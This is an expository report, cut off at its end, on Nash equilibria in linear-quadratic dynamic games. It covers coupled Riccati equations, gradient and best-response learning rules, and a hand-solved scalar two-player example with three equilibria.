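# Nash Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games: What Is Known About Them and When Learning Finds Them

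## Linear-quadratic games, Nash equilibria and learning rules

A linear-quadratic (LQ) game is a model of several players who steer one system over time, each trying to minimize its own total penalty. The system's next state is a weighted sum of its present state and all the players' actions. Each player's penalty is quadratic, growing with the square of the state's distance from zero and the square of the player's own action. For example, suppose two tenants have separate heaters in one room. The state is the gap between the room's temperature and the one they want. Each tenant pays for the electricity their own heater uses, so each would prefer that the other do the heating.

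Engineers use the model for robots that share a space, cars in traffic and electricity markets. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn at once from the results of their own actions, use it as a benchmark. The one-player version has a complete theory, so any trouble with two or more players must come from their interaction.

### The one-player problem

Control theorists call the one-player version the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The state x is a list of n numbers, the action u is another list, and time runs in steps:

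x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The player chooses the actions so as to minimise the total cost

J = Σₜ [ x(t)ᵀQ x(t) + u(t)ᵀR u(t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The matrix Q sets the penalty for a nonzero state, and R sets the penalty for a nonzero action. Both matrices are usually positive definite, which makes these penalties positive. The starting state is often random, in which case J is an average over starting states.

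The best policy turns out to be linear in the state, u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the feedback gain. To find it, one computes a matrix P such that xᵀPx is the cost still to come from state x under the best play. P solves the algebraic Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Q gives the cost of the current state, AᵀPA gives the future cost if the player does nothing at this step, and the last term is how much the best action reduces the total cost. The best gain is therefore K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

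When the state is a single number and A = B = Q = R = 1, the Riccati equation becomes P² = P + 1. Its positive root is P ≈ 1.618, which gives the gain K = P/(1 + P) ≈ 0.618. Each step then multiplies the state by 1 − 0.618 = 0.382, so the state shrinks quickly towards zero. The equation also has a negative root, P ≈ −0.618, with gain −1.618. That gain multiplies the state by 2.618 at every step, so it is useless as a policy. A matrix Riccati equation can also have many solutions, but under standard assumptions only one is stabilising, and that one gives the optimal policy.

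A simple way to reach it is to start from P = Q and repeatedly substitute the current P into the right-hand side. In the example this gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on. Each round of this procedure, called the Riccati recursion, adds one more step to a game of finite length, counting backwards from the end.

### Several players

Now let N players act on the same state:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σᵢ Bᵢuᵢ(t)

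Player i has cost Jᵢ = Σₜ [ x(t)ᵀQᵢx(t) + uᵢ(t)ᵀRᵢuᵢ(t) ] and uses a policy uᵢ = −Kᵢx. The literature calls the game general-sum because the players' costs need not be identical or, as in a zero-sum game, add up to zero. The minus sign in the policy is a convention. Several recent papers write u = +Kx, which flips the sign of the gains.

Once every player has chosen a gain, the state evolves as x(t+1) = Āx(t), where Ā = A − Σᵢ BᵢKᵢ is the closed-loop matrix. The closed loop is stable if the state converges to zero from every starting point, which happens exactly when all eigenvalues of Ā have absolute value below 1. A feedback Nash equilibrium is a set of gains (K₁, …, K_N) that makes the closed loop stable and is such that no player can lower its cost by changing only its own gain.

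Seen from player i, the others' gains are part of the scenery. They change the matrix A into

A₋ᵢ = A − (the sum of BⱼKⱼ over all players j other than i)

and what remains is an ordinary one-player regulator with A₋ᵢ in place of A. Writing its Riccati equation for every player at once gives the coupled Riccati equations:

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + A₋ᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ − A₋ᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ(Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ

Kᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ

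The terms mean the same as before, except that "doing nothing" now means that player i does nothing while the others keep their policies. The difficulty is that A₋ᵢ contains the other players' gains, which depend on their own cost matrices Pⱼ, which depend on player i's gain. Each equation on its own has one stabilising solution, but the full set could still have no consistent solution, or several.

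A solution of the equations is an equilibrium under mild conditions, which *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) takes from the standard textbook by Başar and Olsder. Each player must be able to stabilise the system that results from the other players' strategies (stabilisability), and any growing part of the state must affect that player's cost (detectability). If every Qᵢ is positive definite, detectability holds, and a positive definite solution Pᵢ for each player then automatically gives a stable equilibrium.

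Much of the older theory concerns differential games, in which time is continuous. There the gain is Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢ, a linear function of Pᵢ that does not involve the other players' gains. In discrete time the gain contains both the inverse of Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ and the factor A₋ᵢ, so methods that rely on the linearity fail.

### Horizon and stability

A finite-horizon game lasts T steps and ends with a terminal cost, a last quadratic charge on the final state. One solves it backwards. At the final step each player's cost-to-go matrix is its terminal weight. Given those matrices, the equations for all the gains at the step before are linear:

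RᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ BᵢᵀPᵢBⱼKⱼ = BᵢᵀPᵢA, for every player i

Solving the linear system at each step gives the gains, which determine the matrices Pᵢ used one step earlier. If this system has exactly one solution at every step, the finite-horizon game has exactly one feedback equilibrium.

With one player this condition always holds, because R + BᵀPB is positive definite. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, point out that the corresponding conditions on the weights do not suffice in a game. Consider a two-player game whose state has two coordinates, where player i's action uᵢ is added to xᵢ, A is the identity and R₁ = R₂ = 1. Suppose the terminal weights are the positive definite matrices P₁ = [1 2; 2 5] and P₂ = [5 2; 2 1], with rows separated by semicolons. At the last step player 1's best action satisfies 2u₁ + 2u₂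 = −(x₁ + 2x₂), and player 2's satisfies 2u₁ + 2u₂ = −(2x₁ + x₂). No pair of actions satisfies both equations unless x₁ = x₂, so the game has no feedback equilibrium. Most papers on finite-horizon games assume that such cases do not occur.

The infinite-horizon game has no last step from which to work backwards. Its equilibria are the solutions of the coupled equations above with constant gains. Their relation to the equilibria of long finite games needs separate treatment, because the backward recursion always converges with one player but may not with several.

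The definition of equilibrium requires stability because, if every Qᵢ is positive definite, an unstable closed loop gives every player an infinite total cost for almost every starting state, and any player able to stabilise the system would do so. With discounting, an unstable closed loop can have a finite total cost. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) studies games with a scalar state in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ at most 1. The total cost is then finite whenever the closed-loop factor is below 1/√γ in absolute value. For γ = 0.9 this limit is about 1.054, so a state that grows by 5 per cent at every step still produces a finite total cost.

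The result can be an equilibrium in which no player stops the state from growing. Cavalagli and colleagues also show that this cannot happen if, for at least one player, the weight on the state divided by the weight on the player's own action exceeds (1 − γ)²/(4γ²). That threshold is about 0.003 for γ = 0.9 and 0.25 for γ = 0.5, so the problem arises mainly with heavy discounting or with players who put little weight on the state. Huang and colleagues avoid it by defining equilibrium so that a player may deviate only to gains that keep the closed loop stable.

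### Feedback, open-loop and nonlinear equilibria

In an open-loop equilibrium, each player commits at the start to a schedule of actions computed from the initial state alone. With one player and no noise, the optimal schedule and the optimal feedback policy produce the same path, but with several players the open-loop and feedback equilibria generally produce different paths. Under feedback, a player who changes the state also changes the others' later actions and can exploit this, whereas under open loop the others' schedules stay fixed.

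*Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) traces the first results on open-loop equilibria in games of this kind to 1969 continuous-time papers by Starr and Ho and by Case. Open-loop equilibria are often the easier kind to handle. For instance, without constraints, *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities* (2024) equates the open-loop equilibrium with the solution of a single LQR problem in an enlarged state space.

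How much open-loop and feedback Nash equilibria differ depends on the game. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares them in games where each player controls a separate subsystem but has a cost that depends on the other players' states, as with cars sharing a road. It gives conditions under which the two equilibria coincide, and in other cases it bounds the gap by how strong that dependence is. *Feedback and Open-Loop Nash Equilibria for LQ Infinite-Horizon Discrete-Time Dynamic Games* (Monti, Nortmann and colleagues, 2023) covers both kinds in games that never end. Research on learning is mostly about feedback equilibria, since a learning agent typically adjusts a rule that maps its observations to its actions.

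Most of this work also concerns linear feedback. If all the other players use fixed linear gains, the remaining player faces an LQR problem, and the best policy among all policies is linear. A linear equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when players are allowed nonlinear policies. But restricting attention to linear policies can miss equilibria in which several players use nonlinear ones. These may exist, as Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour note, but nobody has a general method for computing them. Cavalagli and colleagues say they assume linearity because it simplifies the analysis.

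### Why a stationary point is an equilibrium

A learning agent that knows little about the system can still change its gain slightly, see whether its cost goes down, and move the gain in the direction that lowers the cost. This is gradient descent on the cost as a function of the gain, known in reinforcement learning as policy gradient. For a long time it was unclear whether this method would work even for one player, because the LQR cost is not a convex function of the gain K.

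A small example shows that the cost need not be convex in the gain matrix. Let x(t+1) = u(t), with a two-coordinate state and u(t) = −Kx(t). The gains K = [0 10; 0 0] and K′ = [0 0; 10 0] both bring any state to zero in two steps, so both have finite cost. Their average, [0 5; 5 0], has eigenvalues 5 and −5, so the state grows without bound and the cost is infinite. A convex function that is finite at two points is also finite at their midpoint.

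Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent works all the same. Write P(K) for the cost-to-go matrix under a fixed gain K, the solution of P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK). Write S for the expected sum of x(t)x(t)ᵀ along the trajectory, which measures how much the system visits each direction of the state space. The gradient of the cost is then

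∇J(K) = 2ES, with E = (R + BᵀPB)K − BᵀPA

Suppose the gradient is zero at some stabilising K. If the starting state varies in every direction, S is invertible, so E must be zero, and therefore K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Substituting this K into the equation for P(K) gives the Riccati equation, whose stabilising solution is unique. So K is the optimal gain, and the gradient is zero at no other stabilising gain.

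Fazel and colleagues proved a stronger property, gradient dominance:

J(K) − J(K⋆) ≤ λ‖∇J(K)‖²

Here K⋆ is the optimal gain and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. A small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal cost. This property alone does not guarantee convergence, because the cost tends to infinity at the edge of the stable region and a step that is too large can cross it. In the one-number example above, the cost from x = 1 is (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)), which tends to infinity as k approaches 0 or 2. Gradient descent converges to the optimum if it starts from a gain that stabilises the system and uses a suitable step size. Fazel and colleagues also showed that it works with gradients estimated from trial runs, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem.

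Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied gradient play, in which all players simultaneously follow the gradients of their own costs downhill. They observed that each player faces an LQR when the other players' gains are fixed, so a player whose own gradient is zero is already playing its best reply. If all the gradients are zero, every player is playing its best reply. Among stabilising gains, given enough variety in the starting state, the stationary points of gradient play are therefore exactly the feedback Nash equilibria. In general-sum games outside this class, gradient play can settle at points that are not equilibria.

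This result requires every player to observe the full state. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025), which studies a controller with only noisy partial measurements, cites earlier work on the lack of gradient dominance under incomplete state information. The result also describes where gradient play can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. A single player's gradient descent lowers one cost at every step, but a game generally has no single quantity that all the players' steps lower together, and gradient play can even move gains away from a nearby equilibrium.

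### The learning rules

Five rules for updating the gains recur in the research. All start from stabilising gains, and their fixed points are the equilibria. In the table, Pᵢ is player i's cost-to-go matrix under everyone's current gains, S is again the sum of x(t)x(t)ᵀ, η is a step size, and Eᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)Kᵢ − BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ is the game version of E.

| Rule | Player i's new gain | What the update requires |
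|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | Kᵢ − 2ηEᵢS | The slope of the player's own cost |
| Natural gradient | Kᵢ − 2ηEᵢ | The same, and S |
| Gauss–Newton | Kᵢ − 2η(Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹Eᵢ | The same, and Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ |
| Best response | The optimal gain of the LQR with matrix A₋ᵢ | A full solution of that LQR |
| Policy iteration | (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ, with the others' new gains in A₋ᵢ | A joint solution for all players |

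Gradient play requires the least information. A player can estimate the gradient of its cost by making small changes to its gain and comparing the resulting costs, without knowing A, the matrices Bⱼ or the other players' preferences. However, the factor S makes the gain change quickly in directions the state visits often and slowly in others. The natural gradient removes this factor, and Gauss–Newton also corrects for the curvature of the player's cost. For the one-player problem, Fazel and colleagues prove that all three methods converge, and each refinement has a faster guaranteed rate.

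At η = ½ the Gauss–Newton rule simplifies to Kᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ. This gain gives the best current action for a player who values the next state using its old cost-to-go matrix Pᵢ. With one player, the rule is exactly policy iteration, the classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Fazel and colleagues give the corresponding step size as 1, which is consistent with a version of the update without the factor 2. If the other players keep their policies fixed, repeating the η = ½ update converges to the best response. The best-response rule reaches it in one update, and the players may update simultaneously or in turn.

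*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) explains that policy iteration and Gauss–Newton differ when there are several players. In Gauss–Newton, each player improves against the others' previous gains. In policy iteration, the players evaluate their current gains and then solve one linear system for all the new gains together, so that each new gain is a best one-step reply to the other new gains. This requires either a central solver or players who all know the full model, including one another's costs, so it is closer to computing an equilibrium than to learning one independently. The Riccati recursion solves the same kind of joint system in each round, but it updates the matrices Pᵢ by a single backward step instead of fully evaluating the current gains.

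### The open problem

Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games*, describe it as an open problem to determine when Nash equilibria exist, how many there are, and how to compute them all. They study two-player games with a scalar state, where the equations reduce to polynomials, and describe the general infinite-horizon, discrete-time case as still poorly understood. Li and Gajic (1995) claimed that the continuous-time game has a unique equilibrium under conditions much like those for LQR, but Engwerda later refuted this with scalar examples that have several equilibria.

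Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour give a practical reason to find all the equilibria. An engineer who tunes the matrices Qᵢ and Rᵢ to get a certain behaviour needs to know every behaviour the game could settle into, because different equilibria can balance stability and effort differently. Most existing algorithms find only one equilibrium, partly because the whole set is hard to describe, according to Cavalagli and colleagues.

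For learning, the gap raises the question of which equilibrium the players reach. If there are several, the outcome depends on the starting gains and the learning rule, and the players' costs may differ between equilibria. A proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium doesn't show which one they reach. Players may also fail to reach any equilibrium, even when only one exists. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) gives an example in which the only equilibrium is locally unstable and the learning algorithm oscillates persistently. In another example, with several locally stable equilibria, the algorithm may find one of them or oscillate. Convergence also depends on the learning rule and the horizon. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) contrasts general-sum games in which policy gradient need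 not converge even locally with a proof that the natural gradient reaches an equilibrium in finite-horizon games.

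## A two-player game solved by hand

A game can have several equilibria, and learning can miss one of them, even when the game is small enough to solve with school algebra. Take a state that is a single number, two players, and cost weights all equal to 1:

x(t+1) = a x(t) − k₁x(t) − k₂x(t)

If neither player acts, the state is multiplied by a at every step, so it dies out for a below 1 and grows for a above 1. Only positive a needs study, because flipping the sign of a and of both gains leaves every cost unchanged, and at a = 0 neither player needs to act. The calculations below were done for this report, except where a paper is cited. *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) derives several of the same formulas for a game with a discount factor and an adjustable state weight, and its formulas give the same numbers.

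### The first-order conditions

Write c = a − k₁ − k₂ for the closed-loop factor. After t steps the state is cᵗx(0), so at step t player i pays (1 + kᵢ²)c²ᵗx(0)². If c lies between −1 and 1, these payments form a geometric series with the sum

Jᵢ = (1 + kᵢ²)/(1 − c²) · x(0)²

Otherwise the total is infinite. From here on x(0) = 1. Differentiating with respect to the player's own gain, and remembering that c falls by one unit when kᵢ rises by one, gives

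∂Jᵢ/∂kᵢ = 2[kᵢ(1 − c²) − c(1 + kᵢ²)]/(1 − c²)²

The first term in the bracket is the price of acting more strongly. The other is the saving from a state that dies out faster. At an equilibrium the two balance for each player:

kᵢ(1 − c²) = c(1 + kᵢ²), for i = 1 and 2

In any LQ game, a zero gradient means a best reply, so every stable pair of gains that meets both conditions is an equilibrium. For arbitrary positive weights, Salizzoni and colleagues write each condition as a quadratic in the player's own gain, and only one of its two roots keeps the system stable.

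Dividing the condition by ckᵢ puts it in a more useful form:

kᵢ + 1/kᵢ = 1/c − c

The right-hand side is the same for both players. With other weights, the left-hand side becomes kᵢ + σᵢ/kᵢ, where σᵢ is player i's weight on the state divided by its weight on its own action, and the right-hand side stays the same. Each player's condition involves the others only through c, and Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024) use this fact in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* to treat any number of players. The condition also simplifies the cost at any equilibrium of the example to Jᵢ = kᵢ/c.

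### Equal and unequal gains

Subtracting one player's condition from the other's gives

(k₁ − k₂)(1 − 1/(k₁k₂)) = 0

So at every equilibrium the gains are either equal or multiply to 1.

For equal gains, putting c = a − 2k into the first-order condition and collecting terms gives a cubic:

2k³ − 3ak² + (a² − 3)k + a = 0

Even when the cubic has three real roots, only one is an equilibrium. We can show this by treating a as a function of k. For any positive k, the equation k + 1/k = 1/c − c has exactly one solution c between 0 and 1, and then a = 2k + c. As k increases, c may fall, but by less than half the increase in k, so a also increases. Each positive a therefore corresponds to exactly one k.

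For unequal gains, k₂ = 1/k₁, so k₁ + 1/k₁ is the same thing as k₁ + k₂, which is a − c. The first-order condition then reads a − c = 1/c − c, and hence c = 1/a. The gains satisfy

k₁k₂ = 1 and k₁ + k₂ = a − 1/a

Two different positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to more than 2. Unequal equilibria therefore need a − 1/a > 2, which means a > 1 + √2, or about 2.414. (The equations also have real solutions for a below √2 − 1, but there c = 1/a exceeds 1 and the state grows without bound.) Above the threshold there are three equilibria, the equal one and two unequal ones that are mirror images of each other.

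In the more general game of Cavalagli and colleagues, where both players have the same σ and discount the future by γ, the threshold is

|a| > √σ + √(σ + 1/γ)

The threshold is always above 1, so two identical players can have unequal equilibria only if the system is unstable without control. With σ = 0.01 and no discounting, the threshold is about 1.105. If players care much more about their own effort than about the state, a slightly unstable system is enough for unequal equilibria to exist.

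### The game at a = 5

When a = 5, the state grows fivefold at every step without control. The cubic is 2k³ − 15k² + 22k + 5 = 0, with roots of about −0.199, 2.338 and 5.361. The smallest and largest roots give closed-loop factors of 5.40 and −5.72, so both are unstable. The middle root gives c ≈ 0.324 and a cost of 2.338/0.324 ≈ 7.22 for each player.

The unequal gains add up to 4.8 and multiply to 1, so they are 2.4 ± √4.76, or about 4.582 and 0.218, and c = 0.2. The costs are 5 times the gains, or about 22.9 and 1.09. One player supplies nearly all of the total gain and has a cost about 21 times the other's.

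The player with the larger gain would like to do less, but can't do so alone. If it cut its gain from 4.582 to 2.338 while the second player's gain stayed at 0.218, the closed-loop factor would be 2.44 and the first player's cost would be infinite. The second player faces a system that the first has already stabilized, with a factor of 5 − 4.582 = 0.418, so its best response is a small gain.

The players' total cost is also much higher at the unequal equilibria, 24 at either one compared with 14.45 at the equal one. A single planner choosing both gains to minimise the total would set each to 2.414 and reach 14.07, so the equal equilibrium is within 3 per cent of the cooperative optimum. At an unequal equilibrium, the player with the larger gain has a cost of 22.9, close to the 25.04 it would have without the other player.

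| a | Equal gain (cost to each player) | Unequal gains (costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.797 (1.96) | none |
| 2.414 | 1 (2.41) | none, they merge with the equal one |
| 3 | 1.298 (3.21) | 2.215 and 0.451 (6.65 and 1.35) |
| 5 | 2.338 (7.22) | 4.582 and 0.218 (22.9 and 1.09) |

The ordering of costs in the last two rows holds more generally. Cavalagli and colleagues prove that when two players with the same σ have three equilibria, each player has its lowest cost at the equilibrium where it works least, its highest where it works most, and an intermediate cost where both work equally.

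### Where gradient play goes

Suppose both players start very close to an equilibrium and follow gradient play with step size η. Whether they reach it depends on how each player's gradient responds to small changes in the two gains. Since the bracket in the gradient formula is zero at an equilibrium, only the derivatives of the bracket matter. They form the matrix

M = [2 − c² + k₁², 1 + k₁² + 2ck₁; 1 + k₂² + 2ck₂, 2 − c² + k₂²]

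The true matrix of derivatives is M times the positive number 2/(1 − c²)². The diagonal entries give the rate at which each player's gradient changes with its own gain, and they are positive because each player's gain minimizes its own cost. The off-diagonal entries give the rate of change with the other player's gain.

Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 − 2ηλ/(1 − c²)². The distance shrinks for small enough η if λ is positive, and grows for every η if λ is negative.

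At the equal equilibrium for a = 5, the diagonal entries are 7.362 and the off-diagonal entries are 7.981. The eigenvalues are their sum, 15.34, and their difference, −0.618. The positive eigenvalue applies when both gains move together, and the negative one applies when one gain rises as the other falls. Gradient play therefore quickly corrects an error that both players share, but it widens any gap between their gains. With η = 0.01, a shared error shrinks to about 0.62 of its size at each step, while the gap grows by 1.5 per cent a step and doubles in about 45 steps.

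The equal equilibrium is therefore a saddle. With equal step sizes and exact gradients, players who start with equal gains keep them equal and can converge to it, but any initial difference, however small, eventually grows and drives them away. Mazumdar and colleagues prove in general that gradient play does not converge to such a point from almost every nearby start.

At the unequal equilibria, M has two positive eigenvalues, about 24.17 and 0.788. Gradient play that starts near one of these equilibria therefore converges to it, as long as η is below about 0.038.

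Letting one player learn faster than the other cannot make the equal equilibrium attracting. Changing the step sizes multiplies each row of M by that player's step size, as *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) describes for two-player games in general. The determinant of M is then multiplied by both step sizes, which are positive, so its sign cannot change. At the equal equilibrium the determinant is about −9.49, so the 2×2 matrix always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the negative one rules out attraction. At the unequal equilibria, M has positive diagonal entries and a positive determinant, which guarantee attraction for any ratio of step sizes, provided both are small enough.

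### The change at 1 + √2

The threshold for new equilibria is also the point where the equal one loses its attraction. At an equal equilibrium the eigenvalue for the gap between the players is 1 − c² − 2ck. The first-order condition says that 1 − c² = c(1 + k²)/k, and substituting this gives

λ = c(1 − k²)/k

This is positive when k is below 1 and negative when k is above 1. Putting k = 1 into the cubic gives a² − 2a − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is a = 1 + √2. Because k rises with a, the equal equilibrium attracts gradient play when a is below 1 + √2 and is a saddle when a is above it.

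For the unequal equilibria, using c = 1/a and k₁k₂ = 1, the determinant of M works out to

det M = (a − 1/a)² − 4

At a = 5 this is 23.04 − 4 = 19.04. It is positive exactly when a − 1/a > 2, which is also the condition for the unequal equilibria to exist, so they attract whenever they exist. As a falls towards 2.414, the two unequal equilibria approach the equal one, and at the threshold all three meet at k₁ = k₂ = 1.

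### Best response

Best response has the same problem, even though it skips the small steps. A player facing the factor m = a − kⱼ solves a one-player Riccati equation, here P² − m²P − 1 = 0, and sets its gain to mP/(1 + P), where P is the positive root. Suppose player 1 starts at 3 in the game with a = 5. Player 2's best reply is 1.618. Player 1 then replies with 3.112, player 2 with 1.497, and player 1 with 3.241. The gains continue towards 4.582 for player 1 and 0.218 for player 2.

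The slope of player i's best response to the gain of the other player, j, is −M_ij/M_ii. At the equal equilibrium both slopes are about −1.084, so when one player does slightly more, the other cuts back by slightly more than that. A full round, in which each player best-responds in turn, multiplies a small deviation by the product of the two slopes. That product is about 1.18, so deviations grow. At an unequal equilibrium the slopes are −1.038 for the player who does more and −0.565 for the other. Their product is about 0.59, so deviations shrink.

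The product of the slopes exceeds 1 exactly when the determinant of M is negative. The same equilibria therefore attract both turn-taking best response and gradient play, and their stability changes at the same a. Because the best-response curve always slopes downwards in this game, we can also work out where turn-taking best response leads from any start. If player 2 replies first, player 1 ends up doing nearly all the work when player 1's gain starts above 2.338, and player 2 does when it starts below.

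When the players update simultaneously, they still reach an unequal equilibrium if one starts above 2.338 and the other below. If both start on the same side, each replies to a gain that the other is about to change, and the pair ends up alternating between values near (4.582, 4.582) and (0.218, 0.218). The closed-loop factors at these pairs are −4.16 and 4.56, so both are unstable and the cost is infinite at each, even though every update is a correct best reply.

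Cavalagli and colleagues prove the turn-taking result for all σ and γ. As printed, their theorem has the equal equilibrium as a saddle if and only if it is unique. The proof shows the opposite, that it is a saddle when there are several equilibria, and the numbers above match the proof. Cavalagli and colleagues credit Salizzoni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent in Scalar Two-Agent Infinite-Horizon LQ Games*, with the earlier finding that learning settles on one of the two outer equilibria.

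### What depends on the example

This game shows that positive weights and identical players do not guarantee a unique equilibrium, nor do they guarantee that the outcome is fair or low-cost. It also shows that a learning rule that converges may converge to the higher-cost equilibrium. One example cannot show how common these outcomes are, and this one is simple partly because its players are identical.

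If the players' weights differ, there is generally no equal-gain equilibrium for the others to branch off from. Salizzoni and colleagues counted equilibria numerically for a up to 4 in games with q₁ = 0.5, r₁ = q₂ = 1 and four values of r₂, where qᵢ and rᵢ are player i's weights on the state and on its own action. Each game has one equilibrium for small a, three for large a, and exactly two at the boundary, so the new pair appears at a distance from the old equilibrium. When there are three, the middle one still seems to be a saddle for best response and to have the lowest total cost. This held wherever Cavalagli and colleagues found three equilibria in a grid of games with σ₁ and σ₂ between 0.1 and 2, four discount factors from 0.6 to 1, and a up to 5, but a grid search does not prove it in general.

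A game with N > 2 players can have up to 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria. Cavalagli and colleagues show in their N-player paper that if the players are identical, an equilibrium with unequal gains uses only two values, k and σ/k, so it remains only to determine which players use each.

The example is least informative about games in which the state has several dimensions. When each player adjusts a single number, both diagonal entries of M are positive at an equilibrium like these, so the equilibrium can be unstable only as a saddle, and gradient play cannot spiral away from it. Chasnov and colleagues also find that the ratio of learning rates does not affect stability in this one-number case, but when each player adjusts several numbers, an equilibrium that attracts gradient play at one ratio can repel it at another.

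## Exact counts of equilibria when the state is a single number

When the state is a single number, theorems now give the possible numbers of equilibria and, in most cases, a way to compute every equilibrium. As in the hand-solved game, the players affect one another only through how fast the state dies out, so the game reduces to one equation in one unknown.

Rescaling each player's action and cost makes every bᵢ and rᵢ equal to 1 and leaves one weight per player, σᵢ = bᵢ²qᵢ/rᵢ. Players are numbered in decreasing order of weight, so σ₁ is the largest.

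### One or three equilibria in continuous time

In continuous time the state follows dx/dt = (a − k₁ − … − k_N)x, so it decays at the rate d = k₁ + … + k_N − a. If d is positive, player i's cost from x(0) = 1 is (σᵢ + kᵢ²)/(2d). Raising kᵢ by one unit also raises d by one unit, so the cost is lowest when

kᵢ + σᵢ/kᵢ = 2d

The hand-solved game had the same condition with 1/c − c on the right. The two solutions are kᵢ = d ± √(d² − σᵢ), and putting them into the definition of d gives

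a = (N − 1)d ± √(d² − σ₁) ± … ± √(d² − σ_N)

Engwerda (1999), in *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations*, treats each of the 2ᴺ sign choices as a curve over d. The curves start at d = √σ₁ because player 1's gain is not real for smaller d. Every point where one of the curves has height a is an equilibrium.

With two players there are four curves. The curve with two minus signs keeps falling. The curve with a plus for player 1 and a minus for player 2 starts at the same point and keeps rising, so together these two curves pass through every height exactly once. The other two curves share a higher starting point. The one with two plus signs rises from there, while the one with a minus for player 1 and a plus for player 2 falls to a minimum and then rises. If a is below that minimum there is one equilibrium, and if a is above it there are three. Engwerda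 credits this result to joint work with Weeren and Schumacher.

Salizzoni and colleagues contrast continuous time with discrete time, where they find games with exactly two equilibria. Continuous-time games can also have exactly two, when a equals the height of the valley floor. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.5, this happens at a ≈ 1.484. In Engwerda's examples, even counts occur only at isolated values of a like this one.

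For N players, an equilibrium exists by the same argument as for two. The lowest curve falls forever from its starting point. The next curve starts at the same point and eventually rises without bound, so together the two curves reach every height.

For the upper bound, Engwerda multiplies together all 2ᴺ differences between a curve and the height a. Changing the sign of a square root only reorders the factors, so the product contains only even powers of the square roots and is a polynomial in d of degree 2ᴺ. At d = √σ₁ the first square root is zero, so the factors pair off into squares and the product is positive except at special values of a. For very large d exactly one factor is negative, so the product is negative. Because the polynomial has even degree, it is also negative when d is very large and negative. It must therefore have at least one root to the left of √σ₁, where there are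 no equilibria, which leaves at most 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria. If the weights all differ, the game has exactly this many once a is large enough, since every curve except the lowest eventually rises past a.

The number of equilibria can fall as a increases. In Engwerda's example with three players and weights 9, 8.7 and 8.65, the second-lowest curve has a small hump. A line at height a crosses this curve three times when a is between about 5.00 and 5.07, so the game has three equilibria. Just above that range it has one, until a reaches about 5.18 and the line starts to cross the next curve's valley, which adds two more.

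Whether the equilibrium is unique depends only on the three lowest curves, however many players there are. Engwerda proves that it is unique whenever a < √σ₁ − √(σ₁ − σ₂), which covers every system that is stable without control. If players are added whose weights tend to a positive limit, each new player eventually widens the range of a with a unique equilibrium. Adding players who put very little weight on the state can make the equilibrium non-unique at some values of a.

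When there are several equilibria, one might pick the one with the lowest total cost. Engwerda showed that this always singles out one equilibrium when there are two players. With three players, two equilibria can tie for the lowest total, as happens for weights 9, 8 and 5 at a certain value of a, a little above 6.

The results above assume positive weights. Engwerda's *Properties of feedback Nash equilibria in scalar LQ differential games* (2016) fully characterises when the continuous-time game has no equilibrium, one or several, and distinguishes three types of game. In a regulator game every player wants the state near zero. In an economic game every weight is negative, so the players benefit from a large state but are penalised for the effort of maintaining it. A mixed game has players of both sorts. The existence argument above needs only σ₁ > 0, so it covers regulator and mixed games.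 In an economic game the two lowest curves may not meet, and the game may have no equilibrium when a lies in the gap between them.

### A fifth-degree polynomial for two players

In discrete time, Salizzoni and colleagues start from the two best-response conditions. With rescaled gains, player 1's condition is

(a − k₂)k₁² + (1 + σ₁ − (a − k₂)²)k₁ − (a − k₂)σ₁ = 0

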